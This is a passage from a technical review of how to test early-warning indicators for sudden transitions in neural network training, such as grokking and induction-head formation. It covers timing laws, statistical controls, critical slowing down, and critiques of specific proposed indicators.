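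This looks like a threshold that the network has to reach, so the researchers tested whether it was one. After every training step, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at grokking. The networks grokked at whichever norm they were held at, but the time this took followed

T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

At ρ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the median run grokked after 4,077 steps. Under the exponential law, raising the norm by 15 percent, to ρ = 1.15, should multiply this number by e^(7.5 × 0.15), or about 3.1, giving roughly 12,600 steps. The measured median was 13,426. At ρ = 0.85 the law gives about 1,320 steps, against 1,492 measured. At ρ = 1.30 it gives about 38,700, well above the measured 27,925, so it no longer holds there. A finer set of runs put its limit near ρ = 1.25.

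Across this range of norms, the grokking time changed about 19-fold. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed it by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm; Truong and colleagues summarize this as about twofold. Networks held at ρ = 1 grokked at about the normal time, so the repeated rescaling didn't cause the delay. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm drifted back.

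The clamp's advantage as a driver is that all versions of a run can share the same starting weights, data and history up to the moment of intervention. But it is useful in fewer settings, because layer normalization, which rescales signals inside most language models, largely breaks the connection between the weight norm and the timing of the transition. In a small attention model without layer normalization, the same kind of law held, but with an exponent of about 15. The clamp also fixes the weight norm, so an indicator based on total weight size would stay flat in every clamped run, even if it were otherwise a good indicator.

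### Batch size and context length

For induction heads, experimenters can use two ordinary training settings. Batch size B is the number of texts in each step, and context size C is the number of tokens in each text. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the step U at which the heads start to form as

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

When B is 16 and C is 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000. In the denominator, 16^0.37 is about 2.79 and 1,024^0.62 is about 73.5, so the predicted U is about 2,800 steps. The three runs with these settings averaged about 3,200. Raising the batch size B to 512 lowers the prediction to about 780 steps, and the observed average was about 810.

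Whether the larger batch makes the transition come earlier or later depends on how one measures training. Measured in steps, the transition comes 3.6 times earlier. But each step processes 32 times as much text, so an experimenter who plots an indicator against tokens would see the transition move later, from about 46 million tokens to 407 million.

The fit covered 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The equation explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation in timing when Aoyama and colleagues used it to predict groups of models left out of the fit. Seeds affected timing less than settings did. Across six combinations of settings with three seeds each, the standard deviation in timing between seeds was about 2 to 16 percent.

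### Triggering a transition during a run

Experimenters normally choose all these settings before training begins. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, came closer to the ecologists' method by changing the training data partway through. Dong took small Pythia models that could not yet copy repeated sequences, trained them on ordinary text, and then mixed in passages of repeated tokens at a chosen step.

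The ability appeared after the switch in all 10 runs where the new passages made up a large enough share of the data. In the 70-million-parameter model, it appeared in none of the 12 runs with a share of 26 percent or less, and in four of the five with 28 percent. At a share of 50 percent, it appeared about 500 steps after the switch. Two runs that started from random weights also gained the ability, about 700 steps after the switch.

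This sharp threshold could provide unusually close controls, because runs at 26 and 28 percent train on almost the same data. An indicator that rises only at 28 percent would be hard to explain by the data alone. The method has a time limit. After 1,200 steps of ordinary text, the wait roughly doubled, and after 3,600 steps the ability did not appear within another 4,400 steps. Most of Dong's groups had only two to five runs, so the exact waits are less certain than the contrast between 10 of 10 and 0 of 12.

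### Is a run blocked or only unfinished?

If a control run would have gone through the transition later, an indicator that rises during that run may be giving a correct early warning. Counting this as a false alarm would make a good indicator look bad. The history of the weight norm experiments shows that this mistake is easy to make.

In their earlier paper, Truong and colleagues froze the norm after memorization or removed weight decay. None of the six treated networks grokked, while all three untreated ones did, and they concluded that the interventions eliminated grokking. The delay law suggests that the interventions may only have delayed it. At ρ = 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.001, no network had grokked by step 20,000, so stopping there would have made prevention look complete. By step 30,000, at least 12 of the 16 networks had grokked. When Truong and colleagues repeated this condition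 with a limit of 160,000 steps, every network grokked, the slowest in under 47,000. On the attention model, a run that seemed blocked at 30,000 steps grokked at about 74,000.

The same caution applies to Kataria's results. The paper describes weak weight decay as suppressing generalization "regardless of training duration", but the runs ended at 150,000 steps. By the paper's formula, lowering weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes the transition come about 4.4 times later, so some of the 59 runs that did not generalize may have done so with more training.

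The most direct way to check whether a transition has been blocked or only delayed is to train longer, using a timing law to estimate how much longer. Aoyama and colleagues saw no induction heads with context sizes of 4, 8 and 16. For a batch size and context size of 16, their equation predicts a transition after about 37,000 steps. They trained on a billion tokens, which is 3.9 million steps at these settings, or about 100 times the predicted time. The equation may not hold for such short contexts, but this is much better evidence of blocking than a run that stops at twice the predicted time.

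How much extra time is enough depends on how waiting times are distributed. Dong measured this with 60 seeds per condition on an artificial task. On easy versions, the standard deviation was only 7 percent of the average wait, so a run that has waited 50 percent longer than average is very unlikely to be just a late one. On the hardest versions, the wait was nearly memoryless, so a run that had waited a long time was hardly closer to success than a new one. The chance of still waiting at time t is then e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait, and about 5 percent of runs would still be waiting after three times the average.

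Experimenters can also add more of whatever they suspect is missing. Dong used eight times as much text per step while keeping the share of repeated passages at 20 percent, and the models still did not learn copying. Raising the share did produce it, so the problem was the composition of the data rather than the amount. The same test can show that a block on learning holds only under certain conditions. Models that could no longer learn copying at a share of 50 percent could learn it again at 72 percent.

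Another test is to give the network the ability first and see whether it lasts under the control conditions. In a small parity task, Dong let the ability form with 25 percent relevant data, then lowered the share. The ability survived in all eight networks at 2 percent, in five at 0.5 percent, in two at 0.1 percent and in none at zero. If a network cannot keep an ability under the control conditions, longer training under them is unlikely to produce it. Shares in the middle of this range make poor controls because the results vary too much between networks. At 0.5 percent, some networks learned the task within 7,000 steps, others took 83,000 to 159,000, one learned it and then lost it, and one had not learned it by step 200,000.

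The safest way to prevent a transition is to remove something the ability logically requires. Randomizing the labels does this for parity, and removing repetition from the text or a layer from the model has a similar effect on induction.

Where doubt remains, researchers should record a run as unfinished rather than drop it. If seven of ten runs make the transition and three reach the limit first, the median should count those three as later than the limit. Leaving them out makes the transition look earlier than it is. When Dong doubled the training time for groups with unfinished runs, the medians that ignored those runs proved 15 to 19 percent too low, while the medians that counted them were correct in all three cases.

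This problem also occurs in less extreme settings. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) altered runs partway through, and in one task, many of the altered runs from some starting points did not reach 95 percent accuracy within the limit. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), one of ten seeds persistently failed to grok, while the others succeeded.

### What stays random at fixed settings

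The timing varies even when every setting is fixed. Ootani's ten addition runs all started from the same pretrained weights, but their transitions ranged from epoch 320 to 760. The variation therefore came from which examples each network saw and in what order.

Rounding also decides some outcomes. In Ootani's 300 same-seed comparisons, switching between one and four processor threads, which changes the rounding, reversed 49 outcomes. The network grokked only with four threads in 28 of these cases and only with one in the other 21. One network's accuracy fell from 80 percent to zero, and another's rose from 25 to 100 percent. The totals hardly changed, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.9 percentage points in favor of four threads to 2.2 in favor of one. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor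 changed 19 of 100 outcomes, again with almost equal totals of 86 and 85.

If a change in rounding can reverse the outcome, so can a change in the training data. A blocked run therefore doesn't reliably show what its partner with the same seed would have done without the transition, so researchers have to compare groups of runs.

Ootani nearly published three findings that did not hold up. Four-digit arithmetic with modulus 10 seemed beyond the network because all ten runs failed at about 8 percent coverage. Changing the number of threads seemed to cut the success rate from 95 to 55 percent, and using a graphics processor seemed to cut it from 95 to 45 percent. The thread and graphics processor effects disappeared in paired comparisons over 300 and 100 seeds. Ootani calls all three errors seed confounds, but the first seems to have come from the chosen settings, because all ten seeds failed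 and the problem disappeared when Ootani raised weight decay or coverage. Running more seeds reduces the risk of an unlucky sample, but it can't show that the settings are the problem.

The measured time of a transition also depends on the test questions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that a model's success on a copying task jumps at different training steps for different examples. With only one or two test questions, the measured time would vary with the choice of questions as well as with the seed.

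### How many runs are enough?

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Ootani estimates that the 95 percent confidence interval extends 15 to 30 percentage points on either side, so differences below about 30 points could be noise. If nine of ten networks grok, the true rate could plausibly be from 60 to 98 percent. If none of ten supposedly blocked networks groks, the true rate could still be as high as 28 percent.

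Timing can be easier to estimate if it varies little between runs. Estimating the average time to within 5 percent takes roughly (1.96 · v/5)² runs, where v is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Variation between seeds | Where it occurs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | Typical settings in Kataria's experiments | 10 |
| 20 percent | Modular arithmetic, as estimated by Truong and colleagues | About 60 |
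| About 26 percent | Ootani's ten runs, judging by their range | About 100 |
| About 100 percent | Nearly memoryless waits, as on Dong's hardest tasks | About 1,500 |

About the same number of runs *per condition* gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent shift in timing. Larger shifts can be detected with far fewer runs, so Truong and colleagues could easily establish a 19-fold change with 16 runs per condition.

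Lead time needs its own estimate because it is the difference between two moments in the same run. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives an idea of the precision to expect. It defined a timing measure on 15 seeds and then trained 15 new ones. The median gap between two dated moments was 750 steps, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 560 to 1,140. Fifteen runs showed that there was a gap, but the upper end of the interval was about twice the lower end.

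A developer with a single run would care more about the shortest warnings than the median. Researchers need 29 runs that make the transition to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one warning from the shortest tenth, and many more to estimate how short those warnings usually are.

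## Is there reason to expect a warning before the jump?

Training dozens of networks to measure lead times makes sense only if something inside them is likely to change before the jump. The best-known reason to expect this is critical slowing down, the effect ecologists looked for in yeast and water fleas. Another is that a component of the solution may grow for a long time before it affects the loss. But some jumps may come from a random kick with no change beforehand, and others from the way researchers score the answers.

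### Why a system slows down near a tipping point

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, explain slowing down with a ball in a valley. The bottom of the valley is the system's stable state. When the valley flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. If x is the ball's distance from the bottom, it moves according to

dx/dt = −λx + noise

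Here λ is the strength of the pull back to the bottom, and the noise is a stream of small random pushes of strength σ. Three results follow, which Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use to model a stable system:

1. **Recovery time.** Without noise, a displacement shrinks as e^(−λt). It falls to 37 percent of its original size after a time of 1/λ.
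2. **Variance.** The pull reduces the variance V at a rate of 2λV, while the noise adds σ² per unit of time. The two balance when V = σ²/(2λ).
3. **Autocorrelation.** This is how closely the position at one moment matches the position a time Δ later. The share e^(−λΔ) of the old displacement survives, and the noise in between is unrelated to it, so the autocorrelation is e^(−λΔ).

Suppose σ² = 2, Δ = 1, and λ falls from 1 to 0.1. The recovery time and the variance both rise from 1 to 10, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

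The pull weakens near a tipping point because the stable state is about to disappear. The standard equation for this is dx/dt = r − x², where x is now the state of the system and r is how far the driver still has to go. The stable state is at x = √r, and the pull toward it is λ = 2√r, so both vanish when r reaches zero. λ falls from 1 to 0.1 as r falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, which is 99 percent of the distance to zero. After 75 percent of that distance, the variance has only doubled, so most of the signal comes late even in the ideal case.

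A warning can also be hard to detect. Boettiger and Hastings fitted a stable model and a deteriorating one to each of three records, simulated 500 series from each model, and checked how well a rise in variance distinguished them. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the variance test detected 25 percent of the deteriorating series for a simulated population, but only 5.0 percent for one of Drake and Griffen's water-flea populations and 5.4 percent for an ice-core record, about what chance would give. A test that compared the fit of the two models detected 61, 34 and 100 percent, respectively.

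These records had between 16 and 121 data points, while a training run can supply many thousands. But measurements taken much closer together than the recovery time are nearly identical, so the length of the record relative to the recovery time matters more than the number of measurements.

### When the signal is absent or misleading

A large enough random push can carry the ball over a ridge into another valley while λ stays the same. The valley doesn't flatten first, so there is no warning to detect. Researchers who study such events afterward can still see a false warning, as Boettiger and Hastings (2013) showed in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*. They simulated thousands of series from a system with one valley and a constant pull, so that no transition was possible, and selected the few that strayed at least 3.6 standard deviations from the bottom. Variance and autocorrelation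 tended to rise just before these excursions.

The reason is that large excursions are rare but fast. The wait for one grows exponentially with the square of its size, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. The apparent warning is the start of the excursion. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) found the same bias in systems that had switched states by chance. This bias could also make an indicator look more reliable than it is if researchers test it only on networks that made the transition.

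A driver that changes too fast causes a different problem. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, point out that a record has to be long enough to capture the system's rate of response, which is difficult when the driver changes quickly by comparison. A fast driver can also cause tipping by itself, if the stable state moves faster than the system can follow. In a model of this case, *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) found that variance and autocorrelation rose, but only some time after the stable state had moved fastest.

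Slowing down also occurs before changes that aren't abrupt. Kéfi and colleagues modeled vegetation under increasing grazing. Vegetation eventually collapsed when the land could support a large amount of it, but declined smoothly when the land could support only a fifth as much. Variance and autocorrelation rose in both cases, though less steeply in the smooth decline. These increases are useful signs that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but they don't show that a jump is coming.

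In other systems the signs are reversed or hard to find. *Early warning signals*, a review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), describes a model of a prey population whose variance falls as it approaches collapse. In another model, with juveniles, adults and predators, the signal appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the noise acted on them alone. Choosing the right variable to monitor is much harder in a neural network, which has thousands to billions of weights.

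### Does a network in training rest in a valley?

The derivation assumes that the system has a state to return to and enough time to return to it. A network that has memorized its examples comes closest to this, because its training loss is nearly constant, but the time is still short. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained small transformers on modular addition with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, so each step shrank every weight by 0.1 percent. Where the loss is flat, only weight decay changes the weights, and the recovery time is about 1,000 steps. The networks grokked after about 8,900 steps, or nine recovery times, which leaves little data for measuring changes in slow fluctuations.

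Yang, like Nanda and colleagues, used all the training examples at every step, so these runs also lacked the usual source of noise, the random choice of batch. With σ close to zero, the variance stays close to zero whatever happens to λ. An experimenter could still nudge the weights and time their recovery.

Random batches supply noise, but its strength varies. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) found that weights fluctuate less in directions where the loss is flatter. With a constant σ, the formula implies the opposite. If λ falls tenfold while σ² falls a hundredfold, the variance falls tenfold instead of rising. Autocorrelation may be a safer statistic because its formula does not contain σ.

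In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer derive a training indicator from critical slowing down. They record the losses on a fixed set of probe examples over a window of training steps and compute how those losses vary together. If many of the losses begin to rise and fall together, the network may be starting to learn something that affects all of those examples.

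Their proof covers what physicists call second-order transitions, in which the current valley flattens until the system drifts out of it. In a first-order transition, two valleys swap which is lowest, and neither has to flatten. In a post about the work, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, Hennick accepts that a first-order transition need not give this kind of warning and says that networks can undergo both kinds.

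Ecologists face a similar problem. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) notes that many collapses resemble first-order transitions, although the standard warning signs belong to second-order ones. These signs can still precede a first-order transition if the system stays in its original stable state until that state gradually loses stability and disappears. If noise pushes the system out sooner, the warning may never appear.

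### Is grokking a random escape?

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) argue that noise carries networks out of metastable states. They trained deep linear networks on data with two features to learn. From a random start, a network learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started a network in a state that captured only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other.

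The time to escape, τ, closely followed the law for random escape over a barrier:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + c · B/η

B is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and τ₀ and c are constants. A larger batch averages out more of the noise, and a lower learning rate weakens its effect. If an escape takes 100τ₀, doubling the batch size should increase that to 10,000τ₀.

This is good evidence that networks can escape at random from a trap the researchers built, but much weaker evidence about ordinary grokking. Random escape over a single barrier is memoryless, so the standard deviation of the waiting time should be about as large as the average. Waiting times vary far less across replicate runs on modular arithmetic. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, grokking time depended on the learning rate much less than an exponential law would suggest for a high barrier. Yang's networks also grokked without any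 batch noise. However, the near-memoryless waits on Dong's hardest tasks fit random escape better, so the answer may differ between systems.

*Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) proposes a more predictable delay, in which the optimizer's running average of squared gradients builds up until it drives the network out of the memorized solution. If this is right, researchers could watch the buildup directly, even if the valley never flattened.

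### A hidden component that grows

In the alternative to slowing down, the network's current state is already unstable, and the jump is late only because the instability starts out tiny. The equation is the same except for its sign:

dx/dt = gx

Now x is the size of a component the network needs for the new ability, and it grows exponentially at rate g, as in the early part of the S-shaped curve that Saxe and colleagues derived. Suppose the component starts at one millionth of its final size, grows by 0.1 percent per step, and slows only as it nears that size. A loss of (1 − x)² then changes as follows.

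| Step | Size of the component | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.000 |
| 6,900 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 9,200 | 0.01 | 0.980 |
| 11,600 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 13,800 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the first 6,900 steps, the component grows a thousandfold while the loss falls by 0.2 percent. Its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so someone who measured it at steps 2,000 and 4,000 could forecast the jump almost 10,000 steps ahead.

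The difficulty is knowing what to measure. The overall norm of the weights can barely reflect a small component. If the rest of the weights have a norm of 1, a separate component with a norm of 0.01 increases the total by only 0.005 percent. The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues depend on knowing the finished network. Hennick's indicator has a related limitation, since the probe examples must include some that the new ability affects.

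Yang tried to detect the instability without knowing the solution, by fitting clusters to the network's internal states. The fit becomes unstable once the states are spread out enough for the clusters to separate. In the main modular-addition runs, the fit became unstable around step 37, but the jump came around step 8,900. By Yang's account, a hidden pattern grows from noise in between. But the study's measure of how well the internal states separate by answer stayed on a plateau until shortly before the jump, so Yang is inferring the growth from the theory.

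The early instability is also of little use for predicting when the jump will come. It appeared within 60 steps in all 15 runs, whether the network grokked after 1,250 steps, after 38,150, or not at all. The three networks that never grokked had no weight decay, and Yang trained them for 50,000 steps. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps to grok, so 50,000 steps was too short to show that networks without weight decay couldn't. Yang could estimate the delay from the weight decay, but that estimate uses a setting the experimenter chose and a curve fitted to earlier runs, so it doesn't show that the internal measurement can predict the timing.

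### Jumps that come from the score

Sometimes an ability improves steadily and only the score jumps. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this was true of many apparently sudden abilities of large language models. The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes one of their examples, four-digit addition. The share of exactly correct sums rose sharply, but a score that gave credit for nearly correct sums improved more gradually.

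Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |

Anyone tracking per-token accuracy would see it rise from 50 to 80 percent while the all-or-nothing score was still low. In such cases the smoother score is the warning, so researchers don't need to look inside the network.

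The blog post replies that these jumps can still matter. Many real tasks, especially those that involve long reasoning, require every step to be right, so the model's usefulness really does change quickly. Researchers also may not know how to divide a task into steps before a model can do it, in which case they have no smoother score to track.

The argument doesn't explain every jump, either. Schaeffer and colleagues' addition example compares models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run. In sparse parity, the answer is a single bit, so partial credit isn't possible. In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, the test loss stayed flat while the circuit formed, even though test loss is already a smooth score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends finding a hidden measure of progress that predicts the score, to separate the emergence of a mechanism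 from a jump created by the metric.

However, some grokking is caused by how accuracy is scored. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model to imitate another linear model from random examples. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a small tolerance. Test accuracy jumped long after training accuracy reached 95 percent, as in grokking.

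Yet nothing inside the model reorganized. Both losses fell smoothly, and the test loss was higher, so it reached the tolerance later. For a very strict tolerance, the delay is approximately

Δt = ln[1/(1 − √q)] / [2η(1 − √q)²]

where q is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for q = 0.1, about 720 for q = 0.5, and about 56,000 for q = 0.9. As q approaches 1, the delay grows without limit.

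This model would be a valuable control in a validation experiment. Its accuracy curve looks like that of a network that has just formed a circuit, but it contains no such circuit. If an indicator that supposedly measures internal reorganization also rises in this model, it must be responding to something else.

### What an experiment would show

Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by saving a checkpoint before the jump and restarting training from it many times, each with the examples in a different random order. They can also change the weights slightly and track what happens.

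| Explanation | Before the jump | Timing across restarts | After a small nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Fluctuations last longer, and grow if the noise is steady | Similar, if the driver is steady and the noise weak | The weights return more slowly at later checkpoints |
| Random escape | No change until the escape begins | Spread about as wide as the average remaining wait | The weights return as fast as at earlier checkpoints |
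| Hidden growth | One component grows exponentially while the loss looks flat | Similar, once the component is larger than the noise | A nudge that enlarges the component brings the jump forward |
| Effect of the score | A smoother score improves steadily | Similar | No special response near the jump |

The result would also determine what kind of warning is possible. If networks slow down before a jump, one general statistic might work for many abilities. If a hidden component grows, researchers probably need a separate measurement for each ability and some advance knowledge of the solution. If the escape is random, they can only estimate the risk. For example, if the average wait is 10,000 steps, the chance of a jump in the next 1,000 steps is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 percent, no matter how many steps have already passed.

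## Which indicators have risen before grokking, and how informative were they?

Researchers have reported several quantities that change before a network groks, often in every run they trained. Such a record can make an indicator look more informative than it is, because an alarm that always sounds at a fixed early step could also precede grokking in every run. Judging an indicator therefore requires the details of how it was tested.

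### Early oscillations in the training loss

Notsawo and colleagues began the search for a warning of grokking because they wanted to avoid using computing time on networks that would never generalize. They noticed that the loss of networks that grok tends to oscillate early in training. To measure this oscillation, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and computed the energy of what remained, which amounts to the variance of the oscillations.

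Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular addition for 10,000 steps, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They mapped early oscillation energy and final test accuracy across these combinations. The two maps looked similar, which suggested that the first 400 steps of training could indicate the result after 10,000. However, the team set no alarm threshold, gave no error rates, and did not use the oscillations to predict timing. Howe calls the measure a "whether-classifier" and uses it as a baseline for other forecasts.

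A more basic problem is that the learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of grokking, so these settings alone might predict the outcome as well as the oscillations do. A stronger test would compare runs with the same settings but different outcomes, such as Ootani's ten runs with modulus 10 at 20 percent coverage, of which four grokked.

Some of the networks that failed to grok may also have been stopped too early, because Notsawo and colleagues considered it reasonable to end a run 1,000 steps after the point where networks with favorable settings and the same amount of data usually generalized. Large spikes in the loss don't seem to be necessary for generalization. When the researchers limited the size of the gradients, the spikes shrank and the networks still generalized, though later.

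### Swapping two training steps

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposed an indicator that researchers can compute at any point in a run. It measures how much difference it makes to swap two training steps:

1. From the current weights, take a step on one batch of examples, A, and then a step on another, B.
2. Return to the same starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order.
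3. Measure the distance between the two end points, and divide it by the product of the lengths of the two steps as taken from the start.

In symbols, the result is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB is the set of weights after A and then B, g_A is the slope of the loss on batch A, and η is the step size. Xu calls D the commutator defect and uses it as a measure of how curved the loss is. If the slopes were the same everywhere, the order of the steps would make no difference and D would be zero.

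Dividing by the step lengths complicates this interpretation. Suppose a network has a single weight x, with a loss of x²/2 on batch A and (x − 1)²/2 on batch B. The slopes are x and x − 1. From x = 3, with η = 0.1, stepping on A and then B leads to 2.53, while the opposite order leads to 2.52. The gap is 0.01 and the steps have lengths of 0.3 and 0.2, so D is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17. From x = 2, the gap is again 0.01, but the steps have lengths of 0.2 and 0.1, so D is 0.5. The curvature is the same at both points, and D triples only because the slopes are smaller. Slopes also shrink when a network memorizes its examples, so a rising defect does not necessarily mean that the loss has become more curved.

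Xu trained small transformers on six arithmetic tasks with p = 97, four of which led to grokking. The alarm was triggered when the defect exceeded both 20 and 10 times its early baseline (the median of the first three readings). In all 12 grokking runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 percent.

On the other two tasks, the networks never reached 90 percent, but the defect still grew to 30 to 50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold part of the rule. In the grokking runs it eventually grew at least 513-fold, so the two groups were easy to tell apart afterward, but their curves overlapped early in training, when a warning would have been useful. The defect also grew comparably when Xu trained the four grokking tasks without weight decay and the networks did not generalize. Xu therefore concludes that the defect cannot predict which runs will grok.

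Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended the test to two tasks that do not involve arithmetic. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a sequence of 24 brackets and tracks how many are still open. Xu used 2,048 training examples for SCAN and only 50 for Dyck.

A run counted as grokked at the first step where test accuracy reached 98 percent and stayed there for three evaluations. Twelve of 13 SCAN runs and 15 of 16 Dyck runs grokked, at learning rates that varied by a factor of 100 or more. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and, according to the run-by-run results, in all 15 of the Dyck runs. The other SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without any alarm.

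### Why a longer wait gives a longer lead

Xu fitted the lead time as a power of the grokking step t:

lead time = C · t^α

The exponent α was 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck, compared with 1.27 in the earlier work on arithmetic. Xu emphasizes that all three exceed 1, because this would mean that the lead time is a larger share of the run when training is slow. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000, so the lead time was 97 percent of the steps before grokking.

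But an alarm that always sounds at a fixed step s, whatever the network is doing, also gives an exponent above 1. If a run groks at step t, the lead time is t − s, and the slope of lead time against t on a log-log plot is t/(t − s). With s = 1,000, the slope is 2 for a run that groks at step 2,000, 1.11 at step 10,000, and 1.01 at step 100,000.

We can check this on Xu's runs. If we replace the 11 SCAN alarms with an alarm at step 1,000 in every run, the exponent is 1.21, slightly higher than the one Xu found. On Dyck, removing a single run that grokked at step 1,200 after an alarm at step 1,000 lowers the exponent from 1.13 to 0.97. The close fit of the power law isn't evidence for the indicator either. When alarms come early, the lead time nearly equals the grokking step, so the fit mostly compares the grokking step with itself.

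A better test is whether runs with later alarms also grok later when the learning rate is the same. In each row below, the runs appear in the same order in both columns.

| Task and learning rate | Step of the alarm | Step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 / 200 / 200 | 2,900 / 4,400 / 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 / 9,000 / 13,500 | 44,000 / 32,000 / 29,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 / 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,800 / 4,000 / 16,000 |
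| SCAN, 0.0001 | 700 / 1,000 / 1,700 | 6,500 / 7,200 / 7,000 |

On Dyck at the higher learning rate, the alarm came at step 200 in every run, so it couldn't indicate which network would grok first. At the lower rate, networks with earlier alarms grokked later. Three runs per row are too few to establish a reverse relationship, but they don't support using the alarm to predict timing.

Another limitation of the arithmetic fit is that it includes only the 43 grokking runs with a detectable alarm, out of 72 runs in total (four grokking tasks, six learning rates and three seeds). Some of the missing runs grokked so fast that there was hardly time for a warning. Even so, reporting lead times only for runs with an alarm makes the indicator look more dependable than it is.

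The lead time also depends heavily on the accuracy test used to date grokking. In a later part of the SCAN and Dyck study, Xu dated grokking by the first time test accuracy reached 95 percent. For the three Dyck runs with alarms at step 200, this moved grokking from steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 to steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000. The average lead time fell from about 4,700 steps to 800 for the same networks and alarm. The order of the runs also changed, with the last to grok under the earlier definition becoming the second.

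Xu also tried to bring grokking forward by increasing the defect. On SCAN, added noise led to grokking at about step 8,500, compared with steps 9,500 to 17,500 in three untreated runs. Xu reports a 32 percent speedup over the fastest untreated run, but that run grokked at step 9,500, which makes the speedup about 11 percent. One large push to the weights roughly halved the time to grokking on Dyck, but on SCAN it kept the network from grokking within the budget. Repeated pushes had no effect on arithmetic.

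Restricting the directions in which the weights could move delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. These restrictions change much besides the defect, so they don't show that the defect itself drives grokking. An indicator can be useful without being a cause, but it has to distinguish between runs with different outcomes.

### How well the answers separate

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, used the internal states just before a network's final layer, where a network that has learned the rule should represent questions with the same answer in similar ways. Golwala grouped test questions by their correct answer and computed

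ratio = (average squared distance between the centers of two groups) / (average squared distance of a question from the center of its own group)

The ratio rises when the groups move apart or become more compact. Golwala took the value at step 3,000 as the baseline and raised the alarm when the ratio exceeded 2.5 times that value. Golwala had chosen this threshold using a preliminary run with one seed.

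The main test trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97 with eight seeds, taking readings every 100 steps. In every run, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy exceeded 95 percent, with an average lead of 950 steps and a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on a falling weight norm was late in every run, by 450 steps on average.

This alarm did contain some information about timing. Adding 950 steps to each alarm would have predicted the grokking step with a typical error of about 250 steps, compared with about 470 steps (the standard deviation across seeds) for guessing the average. The sample is only eight runs, and the 950 steps come from those same runs, but this is better evidence than the commutator defect provides.

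The comparison with weight norm gives the ratio an advantage, because the ratio requires test questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can track test accuracy directly. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm as 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 percent, compared with about 1 percent for guessing, so the alarm may have marked the beginning of the visible rise in test accuracy. Golwala did not include an alarm that sounds when test accuracy passes a low threshold, such as 5 percent, which would be a fair comparison.

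Because its baseline is fixed, the rule also cannot give a warning before step 3,000, and it gave no lead when networks learned faster. With 40 percent of the pairs used for training, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50 percent it came at the same step. A network trained to combine reorderings of five objects grokked much later, at step 20,200, about 14,800 steps after the alarm. The weight-norm alarm, which was late on multiplication, came 12,600 steps before grokking in this run. The long wait before grokking probably explains much of both leads.

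Another rival indicator shows how easily a rule can succeed by accident. It triggered an alarm when the slowly changing part of the gradient fell below half of its value at step 3,000. In three of the eight main runs, the alarm came at step 3,100, the first reading after the baseline and about 2,000 steps before grokking. In the other five, it came up to 6,500 steps after grokking. Someone who had trained only those three networks would have concluded that this indicator gave twice as much warning as the class-separation ratio.

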